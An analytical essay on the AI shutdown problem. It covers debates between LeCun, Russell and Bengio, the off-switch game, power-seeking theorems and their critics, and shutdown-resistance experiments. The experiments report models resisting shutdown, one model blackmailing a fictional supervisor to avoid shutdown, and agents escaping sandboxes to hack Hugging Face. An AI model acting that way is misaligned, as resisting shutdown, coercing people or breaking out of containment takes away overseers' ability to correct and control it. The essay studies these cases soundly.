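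LeCun's and Russell's claims are compatible. LeCun denied that the systems of the day planned at run time, and he was right about nearly all of them. Russell argued that if people keep building systems to optimise fixed objectives, and keep making them better at it, the result will be a problem, and that one can see this without knowing how future systems will work.

### Possible or probable?

Bengio, who did the most to keep the discussion civil, thought the disagreement depended on whether people can handle misaligned values. He wasn't sure they could, but found it reasonable to think they would be able to in the future. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success while Russell was not.

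That would make it a disagreement about acceptable risk, which no toy model can settle. If failure killed everyone, a 0.1% chance of failure would mean 8 million expected deaths in a population of 8 billion. But the 99.9% was Bengio's own illustration, and nobody in the thread justified that number or any other. Bengio also worried that even if good safeguards exist, someone careless or greedy may leave them out.

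Turner, who had spent that summer trying to prove a formal version of instrumental convergence, thought the participants were confused about what they were debating. He thought they should have specified the environment, stated their beliefs about the objectives an agent might have, and then asked how likely it is that seeking power is the best policy, or that a trained system learns to seek it. Russell had shown that resisting shutdown is optimal in one model. LeCun and Zador mostly argued that real designers would avoid such cases, or that the harmful solution was improbable.

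Their points concern different steps toward the same failure, and each step has its own probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 30% chance that a system's safeguards leave a gap, a 50% chance that the system then finds the gap and gains by using it, and a 10% chance that people then fail to stop it. The chance of all three happening is 1.5%. Mallah's caveats concern the first probability, Zador's point about retaliation the second, and LeCun's guardian machines the third. Asking a sceptic which of these probabilities is tiny, and why, is far more productive than asking whether engineers are stupid.

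The participants were often dismissive of each other. Before the thread began, Russell had told Vanity Fair that LeCun's view was "simply and mathematically false" and that people had explained this to him "in very simple terms". LeCun pasted the passage into the thread, said that Russell had called him stupid, and wrote that the argument mattered only in a fantasy world whose designers were "ridiculously stupid". Russell answered Zador's point about retaliation by joking that 2 + 2 would not be 4 if one of the 2s were a 3. Russell and LeCun each accused the other of "completely missing the point".

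A sceptic who is told they don't understand will naturally try to prove that they do. LeCun did this, and Zador's reasonable question about costs got no proper answer. LeCun listed points of agreement only after Bengio had restated both sides fairly. Turner doubted that anyone changed their mind much, and said he would never introduce a newcomer to the subject through this debate. That seems right for newcomers, but the debate is still one of the best records of what goes wrong.

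### The off-switch game

Russell sketched a solution in the thread, which was to stop building machines with fixed objectives. He had worked this out three years earlier with Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in "The Off-Switch Game". The paper was partly a response to the claim that an AI has no reason to resist being switched off unless someone programs it to preserve itself. For that claim, it cited a 2015 article about the views of Facebook's AI expert, presumably LeCun.

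The robot gains more by deferring when it is less sure what the human wants than it was in the coffee example. Suppose an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and the human knows which.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good (0.6) | If it is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once, bypassing the switch | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
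| Propose the action and let the human decide | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Deferring beats acting by 4, the expected loss the human prevents (0.4 × 10). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human, deferring is never worse than the alternatives and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

The human in Russell's toy MDP, by contrast, switches the robot off at random, so the shutdown is no evidence of whether anyone wants the coffee. If a coin toss decided whether the robot in the table could go ahead, waiting would be worth only half of 2, and bypassing the switch would be better. That robot has a reason to keep its switch only because it treats the human's decision as evidence about what is good.

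As before, the result fails if the human makes too many mistakes. Here the robot should defer as long as the human is wrong less than 40% of the time, but this limit falls as the robot learns. Once the robot is 99% sure that the action is good, it will bypass the switch if the human is wrong more than 1% of the time. A robot that is certain about what the human wants will defer only to a human who never errs. Sometimes people would want the robot not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

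They assumed that people make more mistakes when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of beliefs and errors, and shows that five statistics are enough to determine what the robot will do.

In the example, the robot should also stop deferring if asking would reduce the expected value by more than 4, perhaps because the human is asleep and the decision is urgent. The argument for deferring also assumes that the human is the robot's only source of information about the action's value. If there is another source, the robot may do better to disable the switch, learn the action's value from that source and then decide for itself.

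A less obvious failure arises when the machine knows things that the human doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, imagine an assistant with some code for deleting files. Only the human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Only the assistant knows which version the code is for. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

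| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it is +2. The overall average is then 1. The pair can raise it to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 7/4 if the assistant runs the older code without asking, since the worst outcome is −1, and asks only about the newer code, which may crash the computer. So even an assistant whose goals exactly match those of a perfectly rational human will sometimes act without asking her.

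If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she could always decide correctly, and the average would rise to (3 + 5) / 4 = 2. Partial remedies are less reliable. Garber and colleagues show that giving the human more information, or allowing limited messages between them, can make the assistant defer less.

Designers can't solve all this by making the robot as uncertain as possible about what people want, because a robot with no idea can't pick a sensible action to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from.

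The game's biggest assumption is that the robot's goal is to do what is good for the human. Nobody has shown that current training methods reliably produce that goal, so the game describes something to aim for, and we can learn little from it about existing systems. It is still a good reply to someone like LeCun, because a researcher using it can agree that engineers will want to build in safeguards, then ask which kind a capable planner would have a reason to leave alone.

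### The Munk debate

LeCun and Bengio met again on 22 June 2023 to debate the resolution that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for it, against LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who thought human-level AI was far off.

Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a three-point swing against the resolution and a win for LeCun and Mitchell. According to von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023) and a comment below the post, 67% of the audience supported the resolution beforehand and 64% afterwards, though an early figure was 61%. The voting system broke down at the end, so people voted later by email, and how many did is unknown. A slightly lower reply rate among supporters could by itself explain the three-point swing.

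Munk Debates (2023) also carried a summary saying that only 3% of the audience changed their opinions, which is a misreading. Even if the same people voted both times, a net shift of three points could mean that 3% switched sides, or that 69% did (36% in one direction and 33% in the other). Before the debate, 92% had said they were willing to change their minds, but we can't tell from the vote how many did.

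Von Wendt sided with Bengio and Tegmark, and guessed that Mitchell's flat dismissal made LeCun look like the reasonable person in the middle. Despite this sympathy, von Wendt misunderstood Bengio, and the summary at first said he put the chance of existential catastrophe at 10–50%. Bengio wrote in to explain that the range was for superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among reinforcement learning researchers.

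Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who also favoured the resolution, listed five ways in which the debaters talked past each other. The most relevant was whether to take future safety work for granted. LeCun suggested that there is no existential threat because people will solve the problem, while Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to acknowledge the threat so that they would solve it. Byrnes compared this to the risk of fire spreading through a whole city. Fire departments and building codes make such fires rare, so an outside observer can call the risk minor, but the fire chief has to treat it as extremely serious.

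An engineer who says that AI will be safe may agree with the presenter on every fact. The presenter should therefore ask whether the engineer means that AI will be safe whatever anyone does, or that it will be safe because engineers will do the work needed to make it safe. The second answer is a reason to do that work, and the discussion can turn to how hard it is and who is doing it.

Byrnes also complained that the debaters drifted into how soon dangerous AI might arrive, what governments should do, and whether the subject distracts from present harms. The resolution set no date and proposed no policy. He objected, too, that both sides tried to win through associations as well as arguments.

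Byrnes thinks his main disagreement with LeCun is technical. LeCun believes he knows, in outline, how to build a human-level AI that stays subservient. Byrnes expects that design to produce an AI that pursues its own interests. If Byrnes is right, LeCun's argument that good AI will stop bad AI also fails, since there may be no good AI.

### Where LeCun and Bengio stand in late 2026

LeCun has left Meta (formerly Facebook) and is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, according to *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). In a talk quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called for systems that plan actions to fulfil an objective and are safe by design, unlike large language models, which developers make safe by fine-tuning. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he expects built-in guardrails to make such systems about as safe as aircraft. These systems would plan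 towards an objective at run time, so his 2019 observation that trained systems don't do this wouldn't apply to them, and their safety would depend on the guardrails.

LeCun is no more worried than he was before. In an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he dismissed the year's incidents with rogue AI agents as "totally preventable", including the one in July when OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He said the agents had done exactly what people asked, and the sandboxes meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed". Later that October, in Seoul, he said that AI taking over the world is science fiction and that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets, according to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*.

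Bengio has changed his mind much more. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he admits that for a long time he played down his colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the thought that his life's work might do harm. ChatGPT convinced him that the field was much further along than he had assumed. He has since founded LawZero, a non-profit trying to build AI that is safe by design.

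Bengio is hopeful about a technical solution but alarmed that companies won't wait for it, so his public statements in 2026 can look inconsistent. In January, Goldman (2026) reported that his new research had improved his outlook "by a big margin". By September he was saying that humanity is "losing control", according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). He and LeCun now agree that the leading companies should be building a different kind of AI, though they disagree about how much harm the present kind could do in the meantime.

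Several of the premises LeCun relied on in 2019 no longer hold. He could say then that essentially no AI system was autonomous, and that until someone had the beginnings of a design for one, the debaters were "arguing about the sex of angels". Autonomous agents now carry out long tasks with software tools, and the hack of Hugging Face was a new strategy in the real world by any ordinary standard.

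Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, explains how this can happen even though a trained system no longer receives any reward. Training by trial and error makes a network more likely to choose actions that achieve certain goals, and after training the system keeps behaving as if the rewards were still coming. Self-preservation may then emerge as an instrumental goal, and it is also a common theme in the human writing that models learn to imitate. Bengio offers these as hypotheses, and Turner's objection still applies, since the goal a system acquires may not be the one its developers rewarded. But if Bengio is even roughly right, a system can ignore its training objective, as LeCun said, and still find new and unwelcome ways of doing what training reinforced.

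The premise that competent engineers would include good safeguards has fared worst, and LeCun's own account is the best evidence against it. In 2019 he thought only foolish or incompetent designers would fail to protect against bad behaviour. In 2026 he said that one of the world's leading AI companies had used horribly designed sandboxes. The company failed to prevent the incident, which may well have been preventable.

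His claim that people can correct such mistakes before they become catastrophic has held up so far. The incidents are also weak evidence for the shutdown argument because, by Bengio's account, the agents escaped containment to cheat on their assigned tasks, not to avoid being switched off. Experiments that give a model the chance to resist shutdown test the argument more directly.

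## Answering philosophers who question the theorems

LeCun and Zador had dismissed the fear that machines would resist shutdown as a projection of animal instincts. A proof seemed like a good reply, because a theorem about abstract decision problems doesn't assume that machines have instincts. Alex Turner, who was working on such a proof, said he would send it to LeCun only after it had passed peer review.

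The mathematics persuaded some technical readers. Proving the theorems also meant stating premises that the short version of the argument leaves vague, and philosophers have since attacked those premises with considerable success. Anyone who cites a theorem to readers like these needs to know exactly what it establishes.

### Optimal policies and the off state

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked which actions in a Markov decision process are best under most reward functions, rather than what any particular agent wants. Suppose one action leads to a set of options that includes a copy of everything another action leads to, and the agent can't reach those options any other way. If the rewards of any reward function are then shuffled among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the action with more options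 as favour the other one.

In a small case, an agent that maximizes only its long-run average reward must settle permanently in one of three states: off, in the kitchen or in the garden. The states give rewards of 3, 2 and 1 in some order. Shutdown is the best choice in two of the six possible orders, and staying on is best in the other four. If there were 99 places to settle besides being off, shutdown would be best in only 1% of the orders.

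Turner and colleagues define "power" as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They measure it by averaging, over many reward functions, how well the agent could do from a given state. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in the off state gets 1/2 on average. An agent that can still choose between the kitchen and the garden gets the higher of two random numbers, which averages 2/3. Similarly, a Pac-Man player caught by a ghost is stuck on the "game over" screen, so under most reward functions, including those unrelated to the game's score, the best policy avoids dying immediately.

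The shutdown result applies only to optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments. It also assumes that only long-run average reward matters, so it doesn't cover a robot that needs five minutes to fetch a coffee. Turner and colleagues admitted that learned policies are rarely optimal and that designers usually try to choose a good reward function instead of a random one. They wrote that their results "do not mathematically prove" that superintelligent AI will seek power. But they also conjectured that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, and a hurried reader could easily mistake this conjecture for the theorem.

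### How readers received it, and Turner's second thoughts

An early version of the paper got two very favourable reviews at NeurIPS and one very negative one. Turner conceded that the negative reviewer had found real shortcomings. He and his colleagues rewrote the paper, and NeurIPS published it in 2021. One reader, who considered instrumental convergence a very simple idea, spent hours on the paper and still couldn't follow it. Another complained that readers needed about 20 definitions to understand what the theorems prove. The proof made the argument more credible to people who could check it, but made it harder for everyone else to tell exactly what was being claimed.

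An obvious technical objection is that real systems aren't optimal. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli responded in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) by extending the result to a wide range of decision procedures, including any that depend only on the expected utility of outcomes. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), applies this to trained systems, which it says will tend to seek power "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on".

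Turner came to doubt that condition, for the reasons he gave in *Reward is not the optimization target*. He wrote in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* in 2024 that he had "misdirected thousands of hours" proving power-seeking theorems. He joked that he was something of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments, having written two papers on them.

Turner's main target was a related argument, that training will probably produce AI systems that secretly scheme against us because there are more possible schemers than non-schemers. He quotes a reply by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope. Networks trained on examples of four-digit addition learn to add, even though almost all the functions that fit those examples get the remaining sums wrong. By the same counting argument, the networks should fail on sums they haven't seen. Training doesn't pick functions at random, and there is no reason to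 think it picks goals at random either.

Turner's retraction was about language models with a little reinforcement learning on top, and he excluded systems that people deliberately train to be autonomous agents. When a commenter described very long training on outcomes in rich environments, he agreed that it could be a very bad idea, since people who train for agency may well get it. He also still thinks the theorems are informative about systems that plan with an internal utility function. A sceptic therefore goes too far in quoting his retraction as a refutation of the shutdown argument, as does a presenter who quotes his theorem as proof that trained systems will resist shutdown.

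### Thornley's theorem

Elliott Thornley, the philosopher who argued that there are no coherence theorems, published a shutdown theorem in 2024 that doesn't involve counting goals. David Thorstad, a critic of it, restates it as follows. An agent faces a button that will switch it off if anyone presses it. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to bring one about. The theorem makes six assumptions about the agent:

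- Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- Its preferences are transitive.
- It prefers a higher chance of whatever it likes more.
- It doesn't mind if probability shifts between prospects it is indifferent between.
- It plans backwards, by predicting what it would choose later and taking that as given now.
- It doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what happens as a result.

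If such an agent prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, it will reliably prevent the button from being pressed. If it prefers what it expects to happen with the button pressed, it will reliably press it.

Suppose staying on is worth 1 to the agent and being shut down is worth 0. The chance that the shutdown button is pressed is 10% if the agent leaves it alone, 1% if it tries to prevent a press, and 90% if it tries to cause one. The expected value is 0.90 for leaving the button alone, 0.99 for trying to prevent a press and 0.10 for trying to cause one, so the agent tries to prevent a press. If the designers raise the value of being shut down to 1.2, the expected values become 1.02, 1.002 and 1.18, and the agent tries to cause a press.

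Philosophers have disputed several of the first five assumptions, but the last assumption is the most important here. In the coffee robot example, it amounts to assuming that the penalty c for disabling the switch is zero.

Designers can also avoid the theorem's result by building an agent with a preferential gap between the two outcomes, like the person who can't choose between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. The theorem applies only to an agent that prefers one of the outcomes, and none of its six assumptions requires that preference. It is therefore more useful as a guide to what to build than as a forecast of what AI systems will do.

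### From one goal to many, and from shutdown to catastrophe

Thorstad has criticised both the theorems and the informal argument behind them. He objects to the informal argument, as he did to the coffee robot's assumptions, on the grounds that an agent's other goals may outweigh staying on. As an example, Thorstad (2026) writes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that more money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

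An agent that resists shutdown might not resist it when carrying on would cause a catastrophe. People who argue that AI threatens human existence need to show that it would, because they use the shutdown problem to answer those who say we could just turn a dangerous system off. But a catastrophe would ruin most of what an agent with any concern for people wants. An agent might delay a routine shutdown to finish a report, yet stop at once when told that finishing it would kill everyone. Thorstad thinks defenders of the argument must either assume that the agent places no value on human welfare or explain what would outweigh it.

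This is a strong objection to using the shutdown argument as a step in an argument about extinction risk, but it is much weaker against a presenter who makes a smaller claim. A system that keeps people from switching it off while it corrupts a hospital's records is a serious problem even if it would not end the world.

### The dog that drops it

Thorstad uses the example of a dog to object to Thornley's theorem. On a walk, the dog picks up something disgusting, Thorstad tells him to drop it, and he does. The dog would rather eat it than not, but given that Thorstad has told him to drop it, he would rather drop it. Thorstad thinks the theorem covers only the first preference, which the dog has when nobody has said anything.

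He therefore adds a step in which a person can ask the agent to shut down before it decides what to do about the button. The request can matter in two ways. The first, familiar from the off-switch game, is as evidence that something is wrong. Suppose carrying on is worth 1 unless it causes a disaster worth −1,000, being off is worth 0, and the agent puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 10,000. Carrying on then has an expected value of about 0.9, so the agent prefers it to being off. If an urgent request raises the chance of disaster to 1 in 100, the expected value falls to about −9, and by Thornley's own theorem the agent will want the button pressed.

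The request can also matter in itself. An agent that cares about respecting people's wishes is not indifferent between obeying a request and defying it, even if everything else is the same. This violates the last of the six assumptions. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also includes the shutdown instruction in its statement of the problem, and requires that blocking shutdown always be a worse option for the agent when the instruction is to shut down.

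Defenders have an answer to both points. A warning about a disaster changes an agent's plans only if the agent counts the disaster as bad. An agent that doesn't care about people learns from the same request that somebody is about to press the button, which gives it a reason to hurry. Thorstad accepts that defenders could say this, but wants them to argue that the agent would be indifferent to people instead of assuming it. Thornley does argue that it is hard to build agents that always do what we want, and hard to train them not to tamper with the button. Thorstad replies that an agent can fail to do what he wants without being a threat to his life, and gives his dog as an example.

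The dog example shows that an agent can have a preference for obeying that overrides what it would otherwise do. But people have bred dogs for thousands of years and know a lot about when dogs obey. We know much less about whether training gives AI systems an equally dependable preference, especially in situations unlike those in training.

### Dreamland and the albino snake

Thorstad's best objection to Turner's theorem is a thought experiment he calls Dreamland. It replaces the single off state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can move between but never leave. If eight dream states replace the off state in the small case above, there are ten states in total, and a dream state ranks highest in 80% of the orders. The same counting argument that showed that most agents avoid shutdown now shows that most of them will enter the dream states.

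A defender could accept this, but then engineers could remove the threat by building a Dreamland. The more natural reply is that a sophisticated agent would regard all the dream states as much the same, and no better than being off. Thorstad has a lot of sympathy for this reply, but it gives up the counting argument, because the outcome now depends on what the agent values and not on how many states the modeller includes.

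Thorstad also doubts that shuffling an agent's values tells us much about the actual agent. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the two values produces a man who would rather rob her, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have been that man. His upbringing and experience pushed him towards one set of values, and training may do the same for an AI system.

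Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried in 2023 to connect the counting to training. As Thorstad presents their model, training leaves an agent with a reward function that produces the best behaviour in every situation it has met, and all such functions are equally likely. The agent then faces a new situation where it can shut down or keep going. If a function favours shutdown, swapping the reward for being off with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to produces a function that favours staying on, provided the agent hardly discounts the future. With enough such states, shutdown becomes very unlikely.

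Thorstad objects to the assumption that the functions are equally likely. If they were, an agent that had learned not to steal goats or garden snakes would have at best an even chance of leaving an unattended albino snake alone, because it had never encountered one. Turner had made a similar objection using an experiment in which a network learned to find cheese in mazes. The cheese was always near the top right corner during training. In new mazes, the network tended to head for that corner and look for cheese there, which would be an extraordinary coincidence if training had picked at random among the goals compatible with it.

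The reply was that the theorem is meant to show only that most of the compatible goals tend to lead to power-seeking, not to predict exactly how a network will behave in a new situation. Turner agreed that this tendency follows from the assumptions but still thought them improbable. I think he's right, and a presenter shouldn't rely on the result to say how likely a trained system is to resist shutdown.

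### Gallow's random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Dmitri Gallow concedes more to the defenders than Thorstad does. He grants that we should treat a superintelligent agent's desires as a random draw from all possible desires, and asks what the agent would then probably do. He distinguishes the claim that something would be valuable to have from the claim that it would be rational to pursue, which Bostrom conflates. For example, being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one because of the time it would take and the chance of failure.

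In a one-off choice between two actions, an agent's random desires are as likely to favour one as the other. Gallow finds that when there are more options or several stages, the agent is biased towards actions that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards actions that allow more choices later.

For example, suppose an agent can keep its desires and then choose between two prizes, or change them in a way that commits it to one of the prizes. It may also care about whether its desires change, so getting that prize with changed desires counts as a third outcome. If the values of the three outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, keeping its desires is better two times out of three, because it can then choose the better of two outcomes. Or suppose the agent can take today's prize or wait for one of four others. Today's prize is the best of the five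 one time in five, so the agent waits 80% of the time. This is close to Turner's result about keeping options open.

But a bias towards more choices can lead an agent to risk its survival. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. With at most ten rounds, there are eleven possible plans, and ten of them begin with roulette. An agent equally likely to adopt any plan has a 91% chance of playing the first round.

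Gallow concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis is "mostly false" but contains "grains of truth". One grain useful to a presenter is that an agent that tends to preserve its desires may be unlikely to let people shut it down to change those desires. However, Gallow warns that this bias may not outweigh others in real decisions, and that an agent can be more likely to do something without being likely to do it.

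Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. In a forum discussion of the paper, one defender of instrumental convergence replied that AI systems will plausibly have self-preserving preferences anyway. The defender's reasons were that people roughly have them, current systems seem to have them a bit, and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems without them. This may well be true, but it replaces a claim about what rationality requires with a prediction about what developers will build.

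Nathaniel Sharadin raises a more basic problem in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. The claim that survival "promotes" most goals requires an account of what it means to promote a goal. Sharadin considers two kinds of account, one based on probability and one on fit, and argues that neither supports the frightening conclusions.

### What a solution costs

Whether the theorems describe real systems also affects how much performance is worth giving up to prevent resistance to shutdown. Carissa Cullen and colleagues, building on Thornley's work, trained agents to have no preference between longer and shorter lives. In Thorstad's account of their 2026 paper, the agents collect coins in a small grid and can press a button that postpones shutdown. Training rewards them for reaching each possible game length equally often and for collecting as many coins as they can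 in the time they get. The agents came close to the maximum score on both.

Thorstad compares these agents' reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes: either you will go to jail or you won't, and in both cases you would be better off having kept the money. The argument leaves out that paying makes jail less likely. Similarly, these agents make the most of whatever time they have but ignore that they could get more.

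Suppose the short game offers one coin and the long game offers 100. An ordinary agent postpones shutdown and collects 100. The neutral agent postpones it only half the time and averages 50.5, yet it still gets a perfect score for usefulness, because the measure compares it only with the best result for each length. Thorstad points out that the loss can grow without limit as the long game offers more coins, though with only two lengths it never exceeds half of the long game's coins.

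Part of this loss is intended, since an agent that always goes for the extra 99 coins puts off its own shutdown. But a useful agent sometimes has good reason to keep going, such as recharging its battery halfway through a job, and indifference to its own lifespan would interfere with that too. Cullen and colleagues recognise that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary meaning of the word. How much performance to give up depends on how often ordinary training would produce a system that resists shutdown, and we can't learn that from the theorems.

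### Which version to defend

The main remaining dispute is over what training makes a system care about, which neither side can settle with a theorem. Thorstad is fairly optimistic, because language models understand morality and instructions well. He told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. A defender can reply that a system may understand what people want without wanting it too, and that what a chatbot says it would do is weak evidence of what an agent will do.

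A speaker can defend at least four versions of the shutdown argument, and they need very different support.

| Version | Best support | What the critics have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Staying on would help with most goals | The chess robot; Turner's counting, in some environments | This alone doesn't tell us what an agent with several goals will do |
| An agent that prefers the outcome in which it stays on, and doesn't mind tampering with the button, will tamper with it | Thornley's theorem | The agent may mind tampering, or change its preference when someone asks it to stop |
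| Trained AI systems will often be like that | Evidence about particular systems | The theorems don't establish it |
| They will resist even when people warn them of a catastrophe | Further evidence or argument about what they value | The theorems don't establish it |

Trouble usually starts when a speaker argues for one of the first two versions and then draws a conclusion that requires the last, which a philosopher will notice immediately. It is better for speakers to say at the start which version they are defending, and to use the word "proved" only when they also state the assumptions.

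When an objection holds, the speaker should openly withdraw the stronger claim. For example, if a listener points out that an AI system might also care about doing as people ask, a good answer is, "Yes, and in that case the theorem doesn't apply, so I can't claim that mathematics shows AI will resist shutdown. But a system that cares too little about our requests would have a reason to resist, even if nobody built that reason in." The listener will probably want to know how often training produces such a system, and answering that takes experiments.

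## Using shutdown experiments as evidence

Many machine learning researchers will want to know whether any existing system has resisted being switched off. Several have in some tests since 2025, but researchers disagree about why. Some see evidence of a self-preserving tendency, while others blame ambiguous instructions. A group led by Christopher Summerfield, a cognitive neuroscientist, thinks the experiments have too few controls to rule out the possibility that people are projecting human motives onto machines.

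### The interrupted maths test

The best-known experiment comes from Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish published it in 2026 as "Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs". As Thorstad describes it, thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems, entering a command to get each new one. Partway through, each model received a notice that using the command again would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions.

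The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. Thorstad doesn't find this surprising, because the models were prompted to complete a task and given no reason to think shutdown would do anything except interrupt it.

The results with clearer instructions are more interesting, and a presenter who quotes the 88% to 95% figures should give them too. When the prompt told the models to comply with a shutdown, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when the prompt added that it should allow the shutdown even if this interfered with the task. The rate fell to 2% when the prompt said that shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction".

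Palisade Research says in a fundraising post, *Help keep AI under human control*, that it has briefed dozens of policymakers and that the study has served as "a compelling, concrete example of the control problem". A machine learning audience is more likely to ask for the exact wording of the prompt.

### Google DeepMind's reply

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda asked that question in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* They built a similar test and ran each version 1,000 times on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

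| Version of the test | Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| Shutdown notice partway through the task | 7% |
| The same, with an advance instruction to comply | 84% |
| The same, with shutdown taking precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown only after the task is finished | 100% |

Google DeepMind's team counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including an attempt to hand in the answers early, so the 7% compliance rate doesn't mean that Gemini sabotaged the other 93% of trials. Sometimes the model stopped entering commands because it took that to be the way to accept shutdown. The clarified instructions therefore also explained how to comply.

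Gemini's written reasoning suggested another source of confusion. In 33% of the failures in the original version, and 89% of those in the version with an advance instruction, the reasoning included speculation about whether the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle. In the discussion below the post, a defender of the study compared this to an escape room in which a voice announces that taking the key will end the game. Many players would assume that the real puzzle was to get the key without ending the game.

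The clarified instructions also stopped the behaviour in o3 and o4-mini, with no failures in 500 trials, though the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. Google DeepMind's team concluded that conflicting instructions explain the behaviour, and that the test is too sensitive to wording to show whether the models also have a mild preference for staying on. The team still considered the original result a legitimate concern, because ambiguous instructions can cause accidents.

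Palisade's attempts to clarify the prompt reduced resistance but didn't eliminate it in every model. Google DeepMind's team found that Palisade's wording worked less well than their own. But they didn't test Grok 4, so they haven't explained why Grok 4 still resisted shutdown in 67% of trials after fairly clear instructions.

### What the reply does to the shutdown argument

The reply is evidence only against an innate survival drive, which the shutdown argument does not require, though its readers may think it refutes the argument. The title of Palisade's paper attributes the resistance to incomplete tasks. A clear instruction to allow shutdown works like a larger penalty c in the coffee robot example, so the disappearance of resistance in these tests is consistent with the argument.

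Commenters on Google DeepMind's post argued about how reassuring this is. One side distinguished between a model that resists shutdown because it would interrupt the task in its prompt and a model that training has made likely to preserve itself whatever its task. The experiment is evidence only of the first kind. If a model's goals come from its prompt, developers can also put limits in the prompt, including a rule that shutdown always comes first.

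The other side replied that a model doesn't need a lasting wish to survive to resist shutdown, because it can work out for each new goal that shutdown would get in the way. They also argued that a rule about shutdown fixes only the behaviour that somebody thought to mention. One commenter predicted that a general instruction to follow the user's intent wouldn't have stopped the resistance, a prediction that would be easy to test.

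The disagreement depends mainly on how much control developers have over what a model pursues in each session. A presenter can ask sceptics whether they would change their minds if the model's goal came from training rather than the prompt. A defender of the study expected shutdown resistance to be stronger in that case.

### The fictional supervisor and the chimpanzees

Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic ran a more dramatic test in 2025. As Thorstad summarises it, Claude 4 had access to fictional emails implying that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 pm and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

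*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research of this kind to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Her trainers noted down impressive moments like this without working out how often they would happen by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. He found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs, and that Nim's 16-sign "sentence" was just a string of requests for an orange.

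Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in much of the research on whether AI systems covertly pursue their own goals. They think it relies on anecdotes, often lacks hypotheses and control conditions, rarely specifies what would count as evidence, and describes results in terms of what a model "wants" or "understands". They point out that Anthropic's scenario, as its designers acknowledged, put the model under strong pressure and ruled out other ways to meet its goal. The result shows that the model can produce blackmail, but it provides little evidence of how often the model would do so in a less contrived situation.

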